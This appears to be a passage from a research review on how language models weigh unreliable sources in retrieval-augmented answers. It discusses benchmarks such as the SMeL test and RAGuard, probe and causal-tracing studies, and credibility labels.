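The test has three subtasks. In "ignoring dubious sources", the model reads one untrustworthy document that contains the answer to a question, along with 15 irrelevant web pages, and should reply "I don't know". In "resolving contradictions", it reads a reliable and an unreliable document that give different figures, and should give the figure from the reliable one. In "active filtering", it writes a factual summary from a reliable and an unreliable document that contain different information, and should leave out whatever comes only from the unreliable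 one. Llama 3.3 70B graded the results.

The prompts included an instruction to evaluate the quality of sources and discard the less trustworthy ones, but the models had to work out which document this applied to. The table gives error rates with 4chan as the unreliable source. In the last two columns, Britannica is the reliable source.

| Model | 4chan alone | 4chan contradicts Britannica | Summary from both |
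|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 99% | 15% | 46% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100% | 14% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 20% | 31% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91% | 18% | 46% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 10% | 20% |
| Claude 3.7 (without reasoning) | 97% | 7% | 57% |
| o3-mini | 98% | 1% | 14% |
| o4-mini | 96% | 1% | 24% |
| o3 | 99% | 1% | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37% | 3% | 7% |

OpenAI's o3 gave the figure from 4chan almost every time it had no other source, and almost never when Britannica contradicted it. It could evidently distinguish the better source, but did not treat 4chan as too unreliable to use. Some models in Zhang and colleagues' study had the same difficulty with source histories. Users may often encounter the first case, because the only answer on the web to an obscure question may come from a forum.

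Larger models did not clearly do better. Gemma 3 27B made more errors than the 4B version when it wrote summaries, and Llama 3.3 70B made more than Llama 3.1 8B. The models that reason before answering (o3-mini, o4-mini, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) were much better at resolving contradictions, but they did not always do better in the other subtasks. In summaries, o3 included material from 4chan twice as often as GPT-4o, which does not reason first.

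Ahdritz and Kleiman describe an error in one Gemini 2.5 Pro summary. The model wrote in its reasoning that fan fiction is not a factual source and that it should use the story only if another source agreed. No other source did. The model then drafted a vague sentence about grants for local projects, but its final summary named the "Climate Resilience Grant Program", which appeared only in the story.

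The first subtask measures abstention. The model could write only an answer or "I don't know", so it could not give the figure and add that it came from 4chan. The published results also don't include a test with only a trustworthy document, so they don't show how often a model would reject a sound answer. This hardly matters for o3, which rejected 1% of bad answers, because that rate can be at most 1 percentage point higher than its rejection rate for sound ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected 63% of the answers from 4chan, but that would be weak evidence that it distinguishes between sources if it also rejected 60% of those from Britannica.

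The subtask on resolving contradictions always includes a sound claim, so a model that doubted everything would fail. It measures which source a model believes. Its scoring counts "I don't know" and any reply that gives both figures as errors, even though many users would want to know that the sources disagree. The summary subtask penalises material from the unreliable document but does not reward material from the reliable one, so an empty summary would get a perfect score. A summary that included a fact from a Reddit user would fail even if it attributed the fact to that user.

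Ahdritz and Kleiman repeated the second subtask with real news. They paired 413 Reuters articles with articles on the same subjects from sites that fact-checkers had marked as unreliable. They then had Llama 3.3 70B insert conflicting versions of a trivial detail, such as the colour of Colin Powell's shirt, into each pair. Llama 3.3 70B's error rate rose from an average of 32% on the invented documents to 43%, close to the 50% it would get by guessing. GPT-4o's rose from 20% to 29%. Real and fake news articles are written in much the same style, so part of the models' success on the invented documents probably came from style rather than the stated source. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an error rate of 24%, mostly because it said "I don't know" in 22% of cases. When the researchers asked it to explain one of these answers, it replied that Reuters was the more trustworthy source.

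### RAGuard

Zeng, Gupta and colleagues (2025) examined documents that people had written for their own purposes. *Worse than Zero-shot?* presents their dataset, RAGuard, which contains 2,648 claims by US presidential candidates between 2000 and 2024. The fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had rated each claim, and the researchers reduced its ratings to "true" and "false", with about half the claims in each group.

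To find documents, they had GPT-4 generate search terms for each claim and took the top ten posts from a Google search of Reddit. They then showed GPT-4 one post at a time and asked it to judge the claim from that post alone. They labelled the post "supporting" if GPT-4 reached the correct verdict, "misleading" if it reached the wrong one, and "unrelated" if it considered the post irrelevant to its verdict. Of the 16,331 posts, 16% were supporting, 11% misleading and 73% unrelated.

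Eight models judged the claims with and without posts, and the prompts included a warning that the posts might be unrelated or wrong. The table gives the accuracy of five of these models. The middle columns are for tests in which a search program chose the posts from the whole collection.

| Model | No posts | Top post | Top five posts | Only misleading posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.5% | 70.1% | 68.6% | 36.0% |
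| DeepSeek R1 | 70.0% | 66.9% | 57.8% | 38.3% |
| GPT-4o | 67.3% | 64.8% | 65.9% | 46.0% |
| o4-mini | 63.7% | 62.8% | 63.1% | 33.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 62.5% | 59.4% | 61.4% | 36.8% |

The striking results in the last column follow partly from how the researchers built the collection. They counted a post as misleading only if it had led GPT-4 to the wrong verdict, so similar models were likely to go wrong as well. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash mostly agreed with GPT-4's labels when the researchers had them relabel a sample, which shows that the posts mislead several models. This agreement doesn't show that a careful reader would have judged the posts differently from the models. A careful reader would have done so in one of the paper's examples, because the claim was about 2010 and the post was about the start of the COVID pandemic.

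The middle columns better reflect ordinary use, and the losses there are mostly small. With the top post, the eight models lost between about 1 and 5 points. With five posts, DeepSeek R1 lost 12 points and o4-mini lost less than 1. The search returned at least one misleading post for 21% of claims when it retrieved one post, and for 45% when it retrieved five. These figures are for a collection of only Reddit posts. A search of the whole web would also find newspapers, official statistics and often PolitiFact's own article.

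PolitiFact's verdicts are public, so the models may also have seen them in training. If they did, the first column partly measures memory, and the losses show how easily a forum post overrides a verdict the model remembers.

RAGuard measures only final accuracy. Half the claims are true, so a model can't score well by calling everything false. But RAGuard did not test the models on supporting posts alone, so it is unclear whether a model that resisted misleading posts would also ignore useful ones. The scores also don't show whether a model noticed that a post was only opinion, or would have told the user so.

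Four people judged 64 of the claims for comparison. The two experts did about as well with the posts as without them, while the two people who knew little about politics did better with the posts. This suggests that the posts contain usable information, but four people are too few to show how humans in general compare with models.

### Accommodation

A language model may leave a claim unchallenged even when it can recognise that the claim is weak, and one explanation comes from linguistics. The question "How long did the university take to confirm the result?" presupposes that a university confirmed it. Cooperative listeners usually accept such assumptions without comment so that the conversation can continue, which linguists call accommodation. Cheng, Hawkins and Jurafsky argue in *Accommodation and Epistemic Vigilance* (2026) that language models accommodate a speaker's assumptions by default,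 and that this is why models often fail to challenge harmful beliefs.

The researchers tested the idea on three existing benchmarks, two about misinformation and one about sycophancy. Factors that affect accommodation in people also affected it in the models: whether the belief was the main point of the message, how the wording conveyed it, and how reliable its source was. Adding the phrase "wait a minute" led the models to challenge more of the harmful beliefs. False alarms stayed low, so the improvement can't just come from challenging everything.

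*MedRedFlag* (2026) collected more than 1,100 health questions from Reddit that a clinician should redirect rather than answer directly. Models often failed to redirect these questions even when they had detected the faulty premise. Every question needed redirecting, so the results don't show how often models redirect questions unnecessarily. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) varied the wording of a stated belief and found that some wordings persuaded 16 models more consistently than others. Larger models and those trained to follow instructions were less likely to go along with the belief.

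All of this concerns what users say. A document may assert its claims openly, as the filter report does when it says its product is the safest on sale, and an open assertion is easier to challenge than a presupposition. But the user's question can turn that assertion into a presupposition. A user who asks "How much lead does the safest filter remove?" assumes the company's claim is true. Even the neutral question "How much lead does it remove?" directs attention to the figure and away from who measured it.

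The account fits the results on spin. The models noticed the misleading wording when asked about spin, but mostly overlooked it when asked about the treatment. Asking about spin first, which made it part of the conversation, reduced the effect of spin more than telling the models the correct verdict did. But this prompt also made the models work through an intermediate step, which might have helped for other reasons.

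Accommodation can't easily explain the SMeL Test results. The test's prompts explicitly raised the issue of source quality, and o3 still repeated the figure from 4chan 99% of the time. The models may have a strong tendency to answer whenever the context contains an answer.

### The case against flagging everything

A user who asks for a summary wants to know what a text says. Peters and Chin-Yee take this view, judging a summary's accuracy against the original text whether or not the text's conclusions are justified. By that standard, a model that changed "at least as effective" to "not more effective" would summarize the abstract less accurately, even though it would describe the breast cancer trial better.

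A model can resolve much of this conflict by attributing the claim to its source. "The authors conclude that treatment A was at least as effective, though the difference was not statistically significant" is faithful to the abstract and shows the reader the result behind the conclusion. Both the conclusion and the result come from the abstract, so the model doesn't need to check other sources.

False warnings are also a problem. If errors were equally common on spun and unspun abstracts, the average model in Yun and colleagues' study would wrongly flag a third of the unspun ones, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet would flag about 3%. A developer could reasonably let Claude 3.5 Sonnet give warnings unprompted but have the average model give them only on request.

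A model that corrects a false statement can also fail to report that someone made it. Earlier researchers found that models struggle to acknowledge that a user holds a false belief, as opposed to judging the belief itself. *Can LLMs Navigate Beliefs and Facts?* retested this with nine models and 18 ways of expressing a belief, and found that the weakness shrinks or disappears with some phrasings. The distinction between reporting a claim and judging it also applies to documents. A buyer needs a warning about an advertisement for "the safest filter on sale", but a lawyer who asks for a list of the company's advertising claims needs the list to include that phrase.

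## Measurements of what models represent while reading

When a model repeats an unsupported claim without comment, it may or may not have detected the lack of support, and its answer often can't show which. Some researchers therefore examine the numbers that the model computes while it reads. This requires full access to the model, so the internal measurements below all come from open-weight models. These models have 7 to 32 billion parameters.

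### Probes and interventions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and processes them in a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, for every token. A token's activations depend on the text before it, so the word "safest" has different activations in an advertisement and in a regulator's letter.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations. One common method needs only two averages:

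direction = average activations for true statements − average activations for false statements

The probe scores a new statement by how far its activations lie along this direction. Researchers often report the result as an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect, and 0 means the probe separates the two groups perfectly but scores the false statements higher.

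A high AUC shows that the activations contain enough information to predict the property, but the probe may be using something correlated with it. For example, if the supported claims in a collection tend to be longer than the unsupported ones, a probe for support may be measuring length. Even when a probe detects the right property, the model's answers may not depend on it. A low AUC is also hard to interpret, because the information may be at a different token or in a form that a simple probe can't detect.

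To find out whether a model uses a property, researchers have to change the model's activations and see how the output changes. They can steer the model by shifting its activations along a direction, or copy activations from one run into another. In causal tracing, they corrupt part of the input and then restore the original activations a few at a time to see which bring back the original answer.

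### Asserted premises and the model's own beliefs

Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, used probes to study how one statement affects a model's assessment of the next. They tested Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and two versions of OLMo-7B, all now old. One prompt starts with the question of whether New York has its shortest period of daylight in December or June. Premises follow, such as "New York is located in the northern hemisphere", each labeled correct or incorrect. The prompt ends with a proposed answer, called the hypothesis, and the probe estimates the probability that it is true.

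The researchers consider two ways a model might use a premise. It might accept whatever the text asserts, in which case "December" should become less likely when the text calls the premise about New York incorrect. Or it might rely on its own belief in the premise. A model that knows where New York is would then give "December" the same probability whether the text called the premise correct or incorrect.

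To separate the two, the researchers start from the effect of an affirmed premise:

premise effect = probability of the hypothesis after the premise − probability of the hypothesis alone

They then calculate four error scores as multiples of this effect.

| Score | Probabilities compared | A high score means |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | After a premise of random letters; alone | Gibberish moves the probe |
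| E2 | After an unrelated premise; alone | Irrelevant text moves the probe |
| E3 | After the premise with the label "incorrect"; alone | A rejected premise keeps some of its original effect |
| E4 | After the premise with the label "incorrect"; with the label "correct" | The label changes the probability |

A model that accepts what the text says should have an E3 of zero, and one that relies on its own belief should have an E4 of zero. No model can achieve both, because the two scores always add up to at least 1. Suppose the hypothesis has a probability of 0.5 alone, 0.9 after the affirmed premise and 0.6 after the rejected one. The premise effect is 0.4, so E3 is 0.25 (0.1 divided by 0.4) and E4 is 0.75 (0.3 divided by 0.4).

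The table shows results for one type of probe in Llama 2 7B, using only hypotheses that the premise supports. In the second dataset, the premises and hypotheses describe a picture that the model can't see. The error scores are averages over individual cases, so they can't be calculated exactly from the average probabilities.

| Dataset | Hypothesis alone | Premise called correct | Premise called incorrect | E3 | E4 |
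|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 1.16 |
| Descriptions of pictures | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.28 |

On the science questions, the probe mostly followed the text, even though the premises were true and the model's own knowledge may well have included them. On the pictures, the word "incorrect" seems to have had little effect. Reliance on the model's own belief could produce similar results, but it is a less likely explanation because the model couldn't see the pictures and had no grounds for a belief about whether one showed four children playing in water. A low E4 can therefore mean either that the model relies on its own knowledge or that a denial has little effect on it, and we can't tell which from the scores.

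The instruction-tuned version of OLMo-7B leaned further towards E4 errors in its later layers, so its probes responded more to the label. Schouten and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, even against its own assessment. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that post-training made Llama models favour documents over users.

Irrelevant text also changed the probes' outputs. Probes trained on hypotheses without premises often had E1 and E2 scores close to 1, meaning a premise of random letters shifted the probability about as much as the relevant premise did. Training the probes with premises reduced these scores to around 0.4–0.8 in Llama 2 7B, still high for text with no bearing on the answer. The 13B model was not consistently better.

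The researchers then tested whether the direction affects the model's inferences. In Llama 2 13B, they shifted the activations of affirmed premises towards "false" and used the same direction to read the probability that the hypothesis was true. This probability fell by at most about 10 percentage points for hypotheses that the premise supported, and rose for hypotheses that it contradicted. Changing the probe's reading of a premise therefore changes its reading of a related statement later in the text. The experiment did not measure whether the model's written answers changed.

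### Disputes about truth probes

Several researchers doubt that these probes detect truth. As Schouten and colleagues report, Levinstein and Herrmann found in 2023 that two earlier kinds of probe failed on negated versions of their data, even when the training data included negated statements. Also in 2023, Farquhar and colleagues proved that a popular method for training probes without labels can't single out truth, because an arbitrary probe can satisfy its objective equally well. Both groups point out that a probe may instead detect whether people commonly believe a statement, or whether someone in the text believes it.

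That last possibility matters for documents, where a model has to represent what the author claims separately from what is true. Zhu and colleagues studied it directly in 2024 with short stories in which a character's belief could be right or wrong. They could read both the character's belief and the truth from a model's activations. Schouten and colleagues avoided text about specific people to reduce the risk of picking up those people's beliefs, so their results don't show how a model represents a claim such as "the company says its filter is the safest on sale".

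### An analyst with impossible statistics

In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) used behavioural tests, probes and causal tracing to examine whether models detect impossible statistics in a source, and whether detecting them affects how much the models rely on that source. They tested Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, Qwen3-32B and OLMo 3.1 32B Think in more than a million trials.

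Each trial is a workplace chat in which four sources give different estimates of the same number. In the investment version, the number is the share of customers that a company retains. A senior partner, a bank and one of the company's customers might put it at 85%, 82% and 80%, while an analyst puts it at 49%. The model has to give its own best estimate. Other versions concern the return on an advertising campaign and the prevalence of a disease. The researchers measure reliance on the analyst, whom they call the focal source, with a Source Preference Index (SPI):

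SPI = (model's estimate − consensus) ÷ (focal value − consensus)

The consensus is the average of the other three sources, here about 82.3%. The analyst's figure is 33.3 points below this. If the model answers 55%, which is 27.3 points below the consensus, the SPI is 27.3/33.3, or 0.82. The SPI is 0 when the model's answer matches the consensus and 1 when it matches the analyst's figure.

The analyst's message comes in six versions.

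| Version | What the analyst adds to the figure of 49% |
|---|---|
| Bare claim | Mentions a model of customer losses |
| Method only | 18 months of data on 2,400 accounts |
| Method and valid statistics | The same, with a 95% confidence interval of 46–52% |
| Method and impossible statistics | The same, with an interval of 48.97–49.03% and a tiny p-value |
| Unsuitable method only | Technical terms from an unrelated kind of analysis |
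| Unsuitable method and statistics | The same, with a measure of how well the model fits |

A confidence interval shows how precisely a sample pins down a figure. For a simple proportion p in a sample of n, the 95% interval extends this far on either side:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

A result of 49% from 2,400 accounts has a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. The impossible version gives a margin of 0.03 points, which would require more than 10 million accounts.

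The flaws in the other two subjects are less clear-cut. The advertising analyst reports a p-value of 0.00003 from a test in 14 regions. A p-value calculated by comparing all 3,432 ways of dividing the regions into two groups of seven can't be lower than 1/3,432, or about 0.0003, but the analyst doesn't say they used this method. In the disease version, the analyst reports a correlation of 0.97. The researchers put the ceiling for such data at about 0.75, but they also cite published correlations of up to 0.87, so 0.97 is better described as very implausible than as impossible.

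### How far the statistics moved the estimates

When the analyst was the only dissenter, adding the method and valid statistics to the bare claim raised SPI by 0.445 on average. The unsuitable method had little effect, so the models weren't just responding to technical language. Pradhan and Goley then measured how much valid and impossible statistics each added to the effect of the method alone. Across the three subjects, impossible statistics added about 74% as much as valid ones. They hold that a rational reader should give impossible statistics no more credit than no statistics, which seems right.

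The models could often identify the flaw when they saw only the analyst's message and were asked to review it as statisticians. They named the specific problem with the confidence interval in 95–100% of cases. Five models named the problem with the disease correlation in 75–97% of cases, but GPT-5.4 did so in only 20%. For the advertising p-value, the rates were between 0% and 23%. The published rates cover only flawed messages. All six models also criticised every valid message they saw, which shows that they readily object when asked to review something.

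The advertising results are therefore weak evidence that models fail to use an ability they have, because most of the models lacked it. In the investment version, where detection was almost perfect, the paper's appendix reports a more favourable result than the 74%. It estimates the analyst's share of the four sources' total influence, and a share of 25% would mean equal influence.

| Model | Method only | Method and impossible statistics | Method and valid statistics |
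|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60% | 60% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 44% | 66% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 46% | 62% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35% | 43% | 48% |
| Qwen3-32B | 33% | 40% | 44% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 35% | 51% | 65% |

The first three models gave the impossible statistics almost no credit, as the researchers' standard requires. The other three gave them between half and two-thirds of the credit they gave valid ones. But in the advertising and disease versions, all six models gave the analyst at least as large a share when the statistics were impossible as when they were valid. These shares include trials in which other sources agreed with the analyst, so they aren't directly comparable with the 74%. They still suggest that the average combines one subject in which some models penalized the flaw with two in which none did.

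Results were similar when the models had to name the most credible source in the investment chat. Opus 4.5 chose the analyst 98% of the time with valid statistics, 94% with the method alone and 52% with impossible statistics. OLMo chose the analyst at least 97% of the time in all three cases.

The strongest evidence for the researchers' claim comes from the disease version, where most models could identify the suspicious correlation but gave the analyst more influence because of it. Even there, the two tests differ in task as well as in number of sources. Models do a statistical review in one and give an estimate in the other, which may account for much of the difference in results. Zhang and colleagues found a similar gap between identifying a reliable source and relying on it.

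Some models wrote out their doubts and then disregarded them. In one investment chat, Sonnet 4.5 called the interval "suspicious" in its reasoning, but still gave the analyst's figure significant weight and estimated 52–55%. An automatic judge found that Sonnet questioned the impossible statistic in 29% of its investment traces and endorsed the analyst anyway in 48% of those. The corresponding figures were 15% and 65% for Opus, and 24% and 77% for Haiku. The judge agreed only moderately with a human about what counted as questioning.

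Disclosing a conflict of interest changed SPI by only about 0.02 on average, but some of the disclosures were indirect. In one chat, the words "They came in on the B" disclosed that a customer had invested in the company's second round of funding. A model may have missed the hint, or understood it and given it no weight.

### Prompts that ask for checks

Pradhan and Goley tried adding three instructions to the prompt. The generic instruction was to evaluate all sources critically. The statistical one was to verify that each source's figures were consistent and to flag any that weren't. The third was a checklist of the relevant checks, such as whether the precision fits the sample size, with an instruction to give less weight to any source that failed. The researchers call the checklist unrealistic because whoever writes it has to know in advance what kind of flaw to expect.

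They conclude that even the checklist produced "blanket skepticism rather than selective discernment", but their figures don't support this. The table shows SPI without an added instruction and with the checklist, calculated from the changes they report.

| Model | Impossible statistics | Valid statistics | Difference (valid − impossible) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 → 0.28 | 0.68 → 0.50 | 0.01 → 0.22 |
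| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 → 0.19 | 0.72 → 0.42 | 0.08 → 0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 → 0.38 | 0.40 → 0.52 | 0.01 → 0.14 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.24 → 0.36 | 0.24 → 0.48 | 0.00 → 0.12 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.65 → 0.70 | 0.71 → 0.81 | 0.06 → 0.11 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 → 0.26 | 0.58 → 0.54 | 0.10 → 0.28 |

The checklist improved discrimination in all six models, widening the difference between their reliance on valid statistics and on impossible ones. GPT-5.4 came closest to the ideal. Its reliance on impossible statistics fell by 0.22, and its reliance on valid ones by only 0.04. Opus and Sonnet became more sceptical of both, but much more so of the impossible ones. Qwen and OLMo became more trusting of both.

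The researchers base their conclusion on a stricter test, which a model passes only if it relies less on impossible statistics and more on valid ones. A model can distinguish good evidence from bad without passing this test, though passing would be desirable. The paper gives no margins of error for these figures, so the smallest change, OLMo's, may be due to chance. But if the checklist had no effect and each difference were equally likely to grow or shrink, all six would grow only one time in 64.

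The statistical instruction is closer to something a developer could use, but it had a much smaller effect. It widened the difference from 0.01 to 0.20 in Opus, and by at most 0.04 in any other model. The generic instruction reduced reliance on impossible statistics by no more than 0.02 in any model. Models seem to benefit more from being told which checks to make than from a general request to be careful.

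It is also unclear how much of the drop in reliance on valid statistics was a mistake, because the experiment has no correct SPI value. An analyst with data on 2,400 accounts deserves more weight than a partner's guess, but three sources that agree deserve some weight too.

### Probes for methods and numbers

Pradhan and Goley trained probes on activations from Qwen3-32B and OLMo 3.1 32B, taken at the last token of the prompt, to see what the models represent during these chats. They trained each probe on one subject and tested it on another. A probe should fail this test if it only recognises particular words, and should pass if it detects a more general property.

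| What the probe had to separate | Qwen3-32B | OLMo 3.1 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable and unsuitable methods, in the chat | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Valid and impossible statistics, in the chat | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Valid and impossible statistics, analyst's message alone | 0.87 | 0.88 |

The first row shows that probes for the method transferred well between subjects. Prompt length can't fully explain this. In OLMo, removing the part of the activations that tracks it lowered the AUC from 0.92 to 0.79, still far above chance. The density of technical terms didn't explain it either. But each subject has only one suitable and one unsuitable description of a method, with minor variations, so the probes learned from very few texts. The researchers acknowledge that a probe may be detecting whether the terminology suits the study rather than whether the method is valid.

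They conclude from the other two rows that models represent the validity of statistics when a message stands alone, but suppress this signal when they have several sources to combine. This is doubtful, because the figures in these rows are "separability", the larger of AUC and 1 − AUC, which gives a high score to a probe that ranks messages backwards. A probe trained on the disease data ranked the investment messages exactly backwards when each was presented alone, so its AUC was 0 but its separability was 1. The average AUCs for single messages are only about 0.40 for Qwen and 0.46 for OLMo, both slightly below chance.

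A general representation of validity should point the same way in every subject. The probes may instead have picked up features of the digits. In the investment and advertising versions, the impossible message contains a very small p-value (the valid investment message has none), whereas in the disease version the impossible correlation is larger than the valid one. This would explain why the probes transferred between investment and advertising but came out reversed for disease.

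A probe trained and tested on the investment chats alone separated valid from impossible statistics in OLMo with an AUC of 0.995, so the information is still present in the chats. The drop to chance concerns only transfer between subjects. The last token of the chat also comes after messages from other people, and the model may hold the relevant information at earlier tokens. A more flexible probe also failed to transfer at the last token, but the paper doesn't report a search of other tokens.

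### Causal tracing of the analyst's message

For causal tracing, Pradhan and Goley added random noise to the tokens that describe the analyst's method and statistics. They then restored the original activations for one part of the text and one layer at a time, and measured how much of the original prediction came back:

recovery = (prediction after restoring − prediction with noise) ÷ (original prediction − prediction with noise)

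A recovery of 0 means the restored activations made no difference, and 1 means they brought back the original prediction. The researchers skipped the reasoning step by writing the start of the model's reply themselves, so that the next token would be the first digit of the model's estimate.

In Qwen's lower layers, restoring the analyst's words had the most effect. From about layer 50 of 64, restoring the last position in the prompt, from which the model predicts its answer, had more effect. Information about how the analyst presented the figure thus moves from the message to the answer position. The effect was large when the analyst stood alone and close to zero when most sources agreed with the analyst. This makes sense, since the analyst's explanation matters less when several sources give similar figures. OLMo showed the same pattern, but more weakly.

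The recovery curves for valid and impossible statistics were almost identical, which the researchers take as evidence that the model doesn't distinguish the two. But recovery runs from 0 to 1 in each condition however much weight the model gives the analyst. Matching curves show that the information takes the same route, but the model could still weight it differently. The two messages are also nearly the same, and in the advertising version they differ by only one number. In the disease version, the first digit is a crude measure because one of the analyst's estimates, 10.5%, starts with a 1.

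A further analysis estimated each Qwen component's direct effect on whether the model favours the analyst's figure over the consensus. Their combined effect favoured the analyst's figure more when the method was suitable, but showed no correction when the statistics were impossible. This is better evidence because it measures the size of the effect. It covers only direct effects, and the researchers say indirect ones could partly compensate.

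### Effects of post-training and reasoning

OLMo's developers publish versions of the model from several stages of training, so Pradhan and Goley could see when its behaviour changed. The table shows how much higher SPI was for the suitable method than for the unsuitable one, and for valid statistics than for impossible ones.

| Stage of OLMo 3 | Suitable − unsuitable method | Valid − impossible statistics (95% interval) |
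|---|---|---|
| Trained on example answers | 0.44 | 0.02 (−0.01 to 0.05) |
| Trained on preferences between answers | 0.39 | 0.02 (−0.01 to 0.05) |
| Trained on problems with checkable answers | 0.53 | 0.05 (0.02 to 0.07) |
| More of the same (OLMo 3.1) | 0.61 | 0.06 (0.04 to 0.09) |

Training on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, made the model better at telling methods apart, but the researchers say it did not create a check on the numbers. The model's ability to tell valid from impossible statistics did grow, and its interval no longer includes zero in the last two stages, but it remained small. They plausibly suggest that this is because such problems teach a model to reason from the numbers it receives without ever checking them. The comparison starts after the first stage of post-training, so it can't show how the model behaved before that.

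Reasoning made little difference in the three Claude models and Qwen, which can run with or without it. When the researchers pooled the results across subjects, these models gave impossible statistics nearly the same weight as valid ones in both modes.

### A model's report of its own source

Users can also ask a model where an answer came from, since the answer often doesn't show whether the model got it from a document it was given or from its training. *Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) studies how models answer this question.

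Four models, two from the OLMo 3 family and two from Qwen3, received a one-sentence document and a question such as "What is the capital of France?" The prompt included an instruction to use a relevant document even if it contradicted the model's own knowledge. Given a document about snow, a model answers "Paris" and attributes the answer to its own knowledge. Given the sentence "The capital of France is Tokyo", it answers "Tokyo" and attributes the answer to the document.

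A model might produce this report by looking at the document again, by checking the answer against its own knowledge, or by relying on a trace left in its activations while it was answering. The researchers separated these possibilities by editing the model's cache, which holds two sets of numbers for each token, called keys and values, that the model uses to draw on that token when it processes later ones. They let the model answer, changed part of the cache, and only then asked about the source.

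| Edit made after the answer | Share of reports that changed |
|---|---|
| Remove the document that said "Tokyo" | 0% |
| Replace it with an irrelevant document | 0% |
| Replace an irrelevant document with one that says "Paris" | 0% |
| Copy in the cache for the same question and answer from a run with a different kind of document | 100% |
| The same, from a run with the same kind of document | 0% |

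The results were the same in all four models. The models could quote the replacement document word for word, but it had no effect on their reports. In the fourth row, two runs have the same question and answer, "Paris", but only one has a document that supports it. When the researchers copied the cache for the question and answer from the run with the supporting document into the other, the model reported that "Paris" came from the document, although its document was about something else. Neither rereading the document nor judging the answer can explain this, because the document and the answer stayed the same.

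The researchers next looked for the part of the cache responsible. In the two smaller models, they calculated the average difference between the stored values in runs with a supporting document and in runs with an irrelevant one. They then added or subtracted a multiple of this difference:

edited value = value ± α × average difference

At α = 3, the edit reversed 98.9–100% of the reports, while random edits of the same size reversed at most 1.1%. It also worked on types of fact not used to calculate the difference. After the edit, a model that had just read that the capital was Tokyo, and could still quote the sentence, would report that "Tokyo" came from its own knowledge.

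In another test, the researchers copied the whole question-and-answer cache between runs but kept the recipient's own component along these directions, for both keys and values. Only 1.1% of reports then changed in OLMo and none in Qwen. When they copied only that component, 97.9% of reports changed in OLMo and 100% in Qwen. These experiments show that the model's report depends on the information it holds, whereas the probes of Pradhan and Goley show at most that a model holds certain information.

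The same edit, applied while the model was answering, affected which source it used. When the models were told to follow the document, steering them towards memory switched the answer from "Tokyo" to "Paris" in 71% of cases for OLMo and 51% for Qwen. When they were told to prefer their own knowledge, steering them towards the document switched the answer the other way in 85% of cases for OLMo and 73% for Qwen. Random changes rarely switched the answer, except in the test of steering OLMo towards the document, where they did so in 24% of cases.

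### What the trace may record

Afendulev and colleagues leave open whether the trace records that the model used the document or only that a relevant document was available. The two always occur together in their main comparison. They tried to separate them by keeping the document the same and changing only the instruction about whether to trust it. The resulting directions also changed many reports, but this did not settle the question.

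The difference matters to a user when a model reads a document that confirms something the model already knows, such as that the capital of France is Paris. If the trace records only that a relevant document was available, the model will name the document as its source even when it answered from memory. In three of the four models, copying only the cache for the question changed at least 75% of the reports, while copying only the cache for the answer changed at most 3%. Much of the trace therefore seems to form while the model reads the question, before it has written an answer, which is some evidence that the trace records only availability. The fourth model, OLMo-3.1-32B, relied more on the two parts together.

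The experiments don't measure how often source reports are correct. The researchers kept only the runs, usually 92–100%, in which the model gave both the expected answer and the expected report, so that they could attribute any change to their edits. They used a single wording of the question about sources, and the model had to choose between two labels. All the dialogues were shorter than 300 tokens, and the researchers switched off Qwen's reasoning. Removing documents and copying caches gave similar results with longer Wikipedia paragraphs, but the researchers tested steering only on short, uniform sentences in the two smaller models.

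## Trials of credibility labels and credibility-weighted retrieval

Models that can recognise a reliable source often don't rely on it more than on other sources. Some developers therefore rate documents in advance and build the ratings into the RAG system, so that the system depends less on the model's judgement. In tests where every false document had a low rating, these designs raised accuracy by 20 percentage points or more. The gains were much smaller with real web pages and ratings of real news outlets.

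### Where a rating can enter the system

Suppose a RAG system retrieves the filter company's report, a laboratory's test and an anonymous post from a forum with a low credibility rating. The developer can apply this rating at several points.

| Where the rating enters | What happens to the forum post |
|---|---|
| Retrieval | The system leaves the post out |
| Ranking | The post moves down the list and may miss the cut |
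| Prompt | The model reads the post with the label "low credibility" |
| Training | The same, but the model has practised on labelled examples |
| Attention | The model reads the post, but the system weakens its influence inside the model |
| Voting | The model answers from each source separately, and the forum's answer gets a small vote |

Leaving documents out is the simplest option, but it also removes any useful information they contain. A label in the prompt keeps the text and works with any model that uses the label.

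### Training on labelled documents

In 2024, many models made little use of credibility labels. Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, labeled each retrieved document as high, medium or low in credibility, and found that the labels helped some models and hurt others. They then trained models to use the labels, a method they call credibility-aware generation.

They built about 15,000 training examples from existing question sets, in which each document's credibility label reflected only how well its text matched the question. They gave GPT-3.5 each question with the labelled documents and the correct answer, and had it write an explanation that referred to the documents' credibility. They then trained models to produce these explanations.

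One of their tests used 480 multiple-choice questions about the news. In the hardest version, three-quarters of the articles were fakes that language models had written to support wrong options. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Model | No labels | Labels in the prompt | Labels, after training (same family and size) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 17.9% | 21.3% | 44.2% |
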